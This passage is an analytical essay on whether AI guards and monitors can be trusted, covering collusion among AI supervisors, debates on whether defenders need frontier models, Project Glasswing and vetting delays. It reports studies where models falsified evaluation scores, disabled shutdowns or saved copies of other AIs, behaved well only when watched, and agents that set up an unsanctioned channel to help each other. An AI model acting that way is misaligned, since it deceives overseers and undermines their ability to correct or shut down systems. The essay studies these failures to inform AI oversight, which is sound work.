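The discussion so far has assumed that the guards are honest. A guard with its own aims might cooperate with the attacker, and adding more guards would help only if they didn't collude too. Eric Drexler, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily prevent such collusion, even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts individually. He discussed the idea with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990 and later developed it in his report *Reframing Superintelligence*.

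Drexler argues that a conspiracy gets harder to maintain when it has to include many different parties and any one of them can expose it. If five critics each independently had a 50% chance of staying silent about a deception, all five would stay silent only about 3% of the time. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know they are all in the same position. Drexler thinks good engineering already avoids most of these conditions. Designers want competing proposals and critics with opposing jobs, and they have practical reasons to limit what each system knows and which others it can communicate with.

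Drexler mainly discusses systems that answer questions, whose designers control what they read. A guard that watches agents for months has to read material that those agents wrote, and a firm that runs thousands of copies of one model has chosen similarity over diversity. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents set up an unsanctioned message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. These agents were numerous but alike, and they had found a way to communicate, so large numbers alone clearly don't prevent collusion. But none of the agents was assigned to expose the others, so the attack doesn't directly test Drexler's proposal.

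Experiments described in Kahn (2026), *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, come closer. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California gave seven models the job of evaluating another AI or managing its files, in situations where doing the job faithfully would get the other AI shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all seven sometimes did, by giving false scores, interfering with the shutdown or saving a copy of the other system. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when its past dealings with the other AI had been good. The models also protected other AIs when past dealings had been bad, though less often.

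Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical. A guard that refuses is no use for that job, but it is less dangerous than one that falsely reports that all is well, because its owner knows to find another.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found the same general pattern in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran the same experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, the results also differed from those it had published. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the model would do today.

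The replication also replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired after a bad evaluation. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This makes the behaviour look less like loyalty among machines and more like reluctance to cause someone serious harm. A falsified report is equally bad for the guard's owner in either case, but the cause affects the remedy. A guard might judge more honestly if it weren't told that its verdict would lead to a shutdown, which fits Drexler's advice to limit the information each system gets.

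The experiments reveal a gap in Drexler's argument, though they don't refute it, because the evaluators had no opposing goal and no rival who would gain by exposing them. A guard can protect an attacker out of something like sympathy, without any agreement between them, so restricting communication wouldn't necessarily prevent this. And if models from many developers have the same tendency, as all seven did here, Drexler's five critics could all be lenient in the same cases, which would make them no more reliable than one.

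The replication found that, among five Qwen3.5 models, larger ones were generally less inclined to protect other systems, though the trend was uneven. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to use small models as guards. The larger models may have learned more from their safety training, or they may just have been better at recognising the test.

Further training didn't remove the tendency from a small open model, OLMo-3-7B. The total rate of misbehaviour was 16.3% after the first training stage the researchers could test, 17.5% after the next and 15.1% in the final model. Over those stages, the model copied the other system less but more often behaved well only when watched. A developer who tested only for copying would have thought the training had worked. This is one small model, so others may respond differently.

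### Supervisors that rarely fail

Anthropic would accept a supervisor that very occasionally misbehaves, as long as it doesn't fail on the same occasions as the agent it supervises. If each misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both would misbehave in only 1 in a million. If the same circumstances cause both failures, they would fail together in 1 of 1,000 cases, and the supervisor would add no protection.

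Independence is hard to achieve when the supervisor is a copy of the agent. The supervisor has to read much of what the agent read, so an unusual document that changed the agent's behaviour could change the supervisor's in the same way. A model with different training may be less likely to react to that document. An older guard can have this advantage regardless of whether it is weaker, though an older model from the same developer may share much of its successor's training.

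Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview during its training and testing. It thought collusion between the models was unlikely. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose without relying on the models' scores. They found few important cases that the graders had missed and no sign of deliberately false scores. Reading randomly chosen transcripts provides valuable evidence because a dishonest grader can't influence which ones people read.

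Anthropic also ran small tests in which a model acting as a monitor could overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and found nothing worrying. But another Claude model, Opus 4.6, did most of the grading, and Anthropic says the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Any general tendency for Claude models to protect each other could have affected both the monitor and the grader.

The three invented guards from the earlier comparison give a rough idea of how much a second guard helps. The strongest misses 50% of attacks when it is honest, and 52.5% overall if it also has a 5% chance of deliberately staying silent. Adding the middle guard, which misses 76% of attacks by itself, reduces the misses to about 40% if the two guards' honest mistakes are independent, but only to about 50% if those mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. These figures ignore the small chance that the middle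 guard also deliberately stays silent. In this example, the owner gains much more from finding a second guard that makes different mistakes than from removing the risk that the first one stays silent, which would reduce misses by only 2.5 percentage points.

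## Whether the defender's AI must be the most capable one

A second guard adds little if the attacker is so capable that neither guard understands what it is doing. This concern motivates the defender-must-lead argument, which assumes that attackers will eventually have frontier AI, that a guard's chance of success falls steeply as it drops behind its attacker, and that no other advantage makes up for the difference. If all of this is true, AI used for defence must be at least as capable as any AI it may face, and its owner would have to use the newest model, however little anyone knew about it.

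### Yudkowsky's case against weak guards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about advanced AI, gave a stark version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task that people can. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AGI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to build one too, because the necessary chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He thinks that if the leading developers all hold back, they will only delay this.

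He argues that a developer can't protect the world by building a weak, safe system, because it won't stop anyone else from building a strong one. Somebody therefore has to use AI for a "pivotal act", a step large enough to prevent others from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks a pivotal act would take only slightly less power. He argues that an AI that could carry out a pivotal act could also kill everybody.

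Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts." He argues that if an act were easy enough, people could do it now without waiting for AI. If it is beyond them, they need an AI that can solve problems they can't, and they can no longer rely on that AI being too weak to be dangerous. He also doubts that developers could keep a useful skill and leave out the dangerous ones, since any system that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one.

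Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that anyone should build the strong guard, because he thinks nobody is on course to make one safe. His argument is also about a guard that must stop every developer in the world from building a dangerous AGI. A firm that wants to watch its own agents needs a guard that does far less, so the argument doesn't show that a weak guard would fail the firm.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the idea of a pivotal act misguided in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For instance, if defenders have already fixed the easy flaws in the world's software, a rogue AI will find fewer computers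 to take over.

Christiano also expects AI to become useful for this work well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, because he thinks its abilities will grow gradually. But he states most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them, and the two agree about a lot, including that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were already running somewhere.

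Whether many small improvements are enough depends on whether they build on one another. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, which adds up to about 65% over ten years. A weak guard that halves the yearly risk still leaves a ten-year total of about 40%. But if defenders halve the risk again every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total chance is only about 19%, however long the process continues. Yudkowsky's demand for a decisive act therefore makes sense if the danger stays constant or rises as more developers catch up, while Christiano's alternative works if each year's defences make the next year safer.

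A pivotal act would also be dangerous in itself. Christiano points out that a company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary policy has a better chance, although it would have to be unusually successful.

### LeCun's good AI and Bengio's reply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an optimistic version of the argument in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He wanted developers to share AI as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". If somebody built badly behaved AI, he said, smarter and better-behaved AI would take it down, much as police and armies deal with human threats.

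LeCun thus agrees that defenders should lead, and expects that they will. He sees no dilemma because he thinks people will set the AI's goals, so it will be subservient however smart it gets. But recent agents have taken unsanctioned actions while pursuing goals that people set, so choosing a system's goals doesn't determine what it will do.

LeCun's enthusiasm for open models is also hard to reconcile with his hope that attackers will lag behind. Attackers can download a published model as soon as defenders can, so defenders would need some other advantage, such as more computers or control of the systems under attack. The interviewer similarly objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force that they wouldn't have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans already own very powerful weapons.

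In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio wrote that there are "many flaws" in the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people. An owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well. A few rogue AIs might also defeat many good ones, because the attacker can choose an attack that is hard to defend against. Bengio's main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop secretly and release all at once while defenders struggled to find a cure. People rarely use such weapons in war because they might kill the attackers too, but that wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

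The example also counts against the argument that the defender must have the most capable AI, because it suggests that even the most capable AI might not be enough. Once a disease is spreading, even a very capable AI needs time to test a drug and get it to patients. A much simpler system that screened DNA orders might have prevented the outbreak, so where a defensive system is used can matter more than how capable it is.

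In an earlier article, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), accepted that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue one, though he wouldn't rely on this alone. He was most concerned that somebody would find a better algorithm and suddenly get far ahead of all existing systems, so that no comparable guard existed. He also proposed a rough formula for the risk of catastrophe:

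$$P_A \times [1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)] \times (1-P_D)$$

$P_A$ is the chance that a medium-sized company will be able to afford superhuman AI within ten years. Given that this happens, $P_B$ is the chance that somebody will tell such an AI to do something catastrophic, and $P_C$ is the chance that somebody's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. $P_D$ is the chance that existing defences will protect us anyway.

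If each of these is 50%, the risk is about 19%. Raising $P_D$ to 80% with better guards would reduce the risk to 7.5%. Keeping the same guards but restricting access so that $P_B$ and $P_C$ fall to 5% each would reduce it to 2.4%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument shouldn't treat attackers' access to frontier AI as inevitable. Governments and developers have some control over who gets it and when.

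### Does defence take the same skills as attack?

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* claims that an AI defending humanity indefinitely against an existential threat from another AI needs broadly all of that AI's capabilities. Hackers and security staff both have to understand how computer systems work and where they are weak. Security services have to be able to win a gunfight with terrorists. Even a lopsided war between an army and guerrillas includes many small fights between similar groups of soldiers, who need similar skills.

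The author admits that the thesis is not well argued and may be too strong. The thesis is also more about kinds of skill than amounts. The author allows that a defender may need less of a particular skill than the attacker has, but still concludes that weak AI can't defend against strong AI. That conclusion doesn't follow. A security team has to know how intruders work, but if it controls the doors, it can be worse than they are at breaking in.

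The author also says the thesis could fail because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to make sure that none is left. If a program has 50 flaws that an attacker could find, and the guard has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it will find them all only about 8% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, it will still find them all only about 61% of the time. But a defender can also remove a whole category of flaws at once, for example by using formally verified software, which takes different skills from hacking.

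The argument that the defender's AI must be the most capable one is weakest when the task is to stop another AI. Ending a job with OpenAI's Control Room requires no understanding of the job. If an AI has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, a more capable defender might be better at finding it, but someone would still need the authority to switch those computers off.

For detection, access to a model's internals and transcripts can make up for a lot of missing ability. An outsider without that access has to recognise an attack from its effects, which probably takes more skill.

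Judging is harder because the guard may have to follow a plan it couldn't have thought of itself. If the capability gap is large enough, following the plan could be impossible. But the guard can often reread the evidence or use a critic. Hugging Face's investigation, which used a model that was probably weaker, suggests that a guard some months behind can still be useful.

The argument for giving defenders the most capable AI is strongest when the task is fixing flaws. If only the newest models can find a flaw, a defender with an older model will leave it open, and an attacker with a newer model may find it. A defender who gets the newest model first can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. Anthropic began putting this idea into practice in April 2026.

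### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, explained that many companies would soon have similar models, and that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards to prevent serious misuse. The project was meant to give defenders a head start. *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

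After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but the increase is fairly good evidence that a defender with an older model would have missed some flaws.

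Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. By May, the projects had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since the usual deadline is 90 days, but it admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

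When repairing software, having the authority to change it can matter more than having the most capable model. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The comparison with the 75 patches isn't exact, because the 2,100 may include minor flaws. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code, whereas open-source patches usually depend on volunteers.

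The problem persisted almost five months into the project, when Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then. Its main ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 more as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic had withdrawn 245, more than had been fixed, which made Garrity doubt its claim that over 91% of checked findings were real. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

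The records are also inconsistent, as Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, about twice as many as the ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he isn't disinterested, but anyone can check these figures. The figures probably leave out much of what partners fixed in their own software, so they are a poor measure of the whole project.

They are more useful for judging how long a head start has to last. Maintainers would need more than four years to fix the 2,096 reported flaws at the ledger's rate of about 40 fixes a month, or about two years at the dashboard's rate. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by only a few months, though they may take longer to match Mythos Preview. Unless maintainers speed up, many of these flaws could still be open when attackers have a model that can find them.

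In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic wants people to trust its claims without seeing the details. His short post gives no measurements of its own, and Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise. But if he is right, defenders could have found many of the same flaws with models people already knew more about.

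Much of the delay comes from people checking the AI's work. Reviewers reproduce each flaw, reassess how serious it is and look for existing fixes before they write to the maintainers. Because they check each finding themselves, they can use a model that nobody fully trusts.

Anthropic also advises defenders to take older precautions, such as requiring more than a password to log in and keeping comprehensive logs. These improve security even if a particular patch doesn't arrive in time. Such general measures also weaken the argument that the defender must have the most capable AI, since they work against flaws that no guard has found.

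OpenAI has similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra, giving only a small group of testers the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Such restrictions make it harder for attackers to use the most capable models, but they also hold back defenders who haven't been approved, as Hugging Face found. A defender who waits for an emergency before applying for access may have to use a weaker model.

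### How far behind a trusted guard has to be

The newest model has the shortest track record. If people need six months after a model is finished to gather enough evidence to trust it as a guard, the best guard they trust will be at least six months old. How much weaker it will be than the most capable models depends on the length of that delay and how quickly AI improves.

Researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. If the vetting delay is $V$ months and this length doubles every $T$ months, then

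$$\frac{\text{trusted guard's task length}}{\text{frontier task length}} = 2^{-V/T}$$

Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, roughly the pace Anthropic estimated in June 2026. A trusted guard six months behind the most capable AI is then one and a half doublings behind, so it can complete tasks about 35% as long. If the most capable AI can complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, the trusted guard can complete tasks that take a person about eight and a half hours.

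| Vetting delay | Share of frontier, doubling every 4 months | Share of frontier, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 92% |
| 3 months | 59% | 77% |
| 6 months | 35% | 59% |
| 12 months | 13% | 35% |

Only the ratio of $V$ to $T$ matters, so halving the delay helps as much as halving the pace of progress. The guard also keeps ageing until its replacement is ready. If the developer finishes a new model every three months and vets each for six, the guard will be nine months old just before the next one takes over. With a four-month doubling time, its task length will then be about a fifth of the frontier's.

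A guard with a third of the frontier's task length doesn't necessarily catch a third as many attacks. Suppose each doubling of task length gives the attacker 100 rating points. A six-month delay then gives the attacker 150 points, which lowers the guard's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 30%. If the guard's position gives it a 400-point advantage, its chance falls only from 91% to 81%. Nobody has measured how many points a doubling adds, and the number probably differs from job to job.

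The attacker may also be behind the frontier. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail it by 4 to 7 months. If that holds, a trusted guard six months behind the frontier would be between two months behind and one month ahead of an attacker using those models, so waiting until a guard can be trusted would put the defender at little disadvantage. The delay matters much more to a developer that has to guard against its own newest model, or to anyone facing an attacker who has stolen a frontier model or got around its safeguards.

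Some jobs also require less vetting of the model. Anthropic could use Mythos Preview almost immediately to look for flaws because people checked what it found. An owner might use the newest model for work that people can check and an older one for decisions that take effect at once. But when the job is repair, the older model may be unable to tell whether the newer model's patch is safe.

### Pacing the frontier

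In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

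Slower progress would help guards even if vetting took just as long. If the doubling time for task length rose from four months to eight, a guard with a six-month delay could handle tasks 59% as long as the frontier model could, up from 35%. Slower progress should also mean smaller jumps between models, which would make an older model's good record better evidence about its successor.

A short pause helps only for a while. If developers stopped for two months but kept vetting existing models, the trusted guard's lag would shrink from six months of progress to four, then return to six within six months of the restart. The pause also has to apply to models that developers use themselves, because a company's guards still have to deal with a model that does research inside the company, even if it is withheld from customers.

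Yudkowsky objects that when powerful developers hold back, they only postpone the danger. But vetting takes time, so the delay is valuable if people use it to learn which guards they can trust. It is much less valuable if more time won't settle the remaining doubts, for example because a model can tell when it is being tested.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay without slowing anyone down, because they could start work before a model is finished. If this cut the delay from six months to four, the trusted guard's task length would be half the frontier's instead of 35%. Apollo had three days to test Astra, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But behaviour can change late in training, as it did when Anthropic made Mythos Preview less prone to destructive shortcuts, so evaluators would have to repeat some tests on the final version. Evidence from ordinary use would still take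 months to collect.

The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival who refuses will take the lead. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of its rival and halves its pace. The rival keeps its pace and catches up after six months. After a year, the rival is ahead by three months of progress at the original pace.

The slowdown's effect on the careful developer's guards depends on whose models they watch. Because vetting takes six months, the developer's trusted guard used to trail the developer's newest model by six months of progress at the old pace. Six months after the slowdown begins, that gap has shrunk to three months, and it stays there. The same guard started three months behind the rival's newest model. That gap doesn't change for the first six months of the slowdown, but it reaches six months by the end of the year and keeps growing.

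A developer can therefore make its own agents safer to supervise by slowing down alone, and this would be worth doing even if rivals carried on. Slowing down alone can't protect outsiders from the rivals' AI, so Amodei's proposals for coordination matter mainly for that protection, and they are the ones that no company can carry out by itself. Rivals would also benefit from slowing down, since their trusted guards lag behind their newest models too, but they may care more about being first.

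### When one company's AI is the only match for itself

A rival may not be close behind if AI speeds up AI research. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a three-month lead lets the leading company's AI complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. This is close to the sudden jump that Bengio worries about, in which the people in charge of the new system have "something like dynamite in their hands".

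If the doubling time were one month, a guard that had taken six months to vet could handle tasks only 1/64 as long as the frontier AI could. If the defender-must-lead argument is right, only the leading company's newest AI could then guard against that same AI. Governments and other firms would depend on it, and nobody would have had time to find out whether it was trustworthy.

The company would also be a problem, because a guard loyal to its developer can still work against the customers who rely on it if the developer tells it to. Christiano makes a similar point in his reply, that whoever owns the power needed for a pivotal act could use it for almost anything.

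A government could require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company had the best defensive model to itself. But attackers might buy the model too, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to keep such a model from them. A compromise would be to give governments and independent defenders early access, as Glasswing does on a small scale. More defenders could then use the model, but they would all depend on one model, with its blind spots and possibly hidden aims.

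Even without very capable AI, governments could still order a company to shut down a data centre, or have its electricity cut off. But to decide when to do this, they would need to know what the company's AI was doing, and they might have to rely on the company's own monitors to find out.
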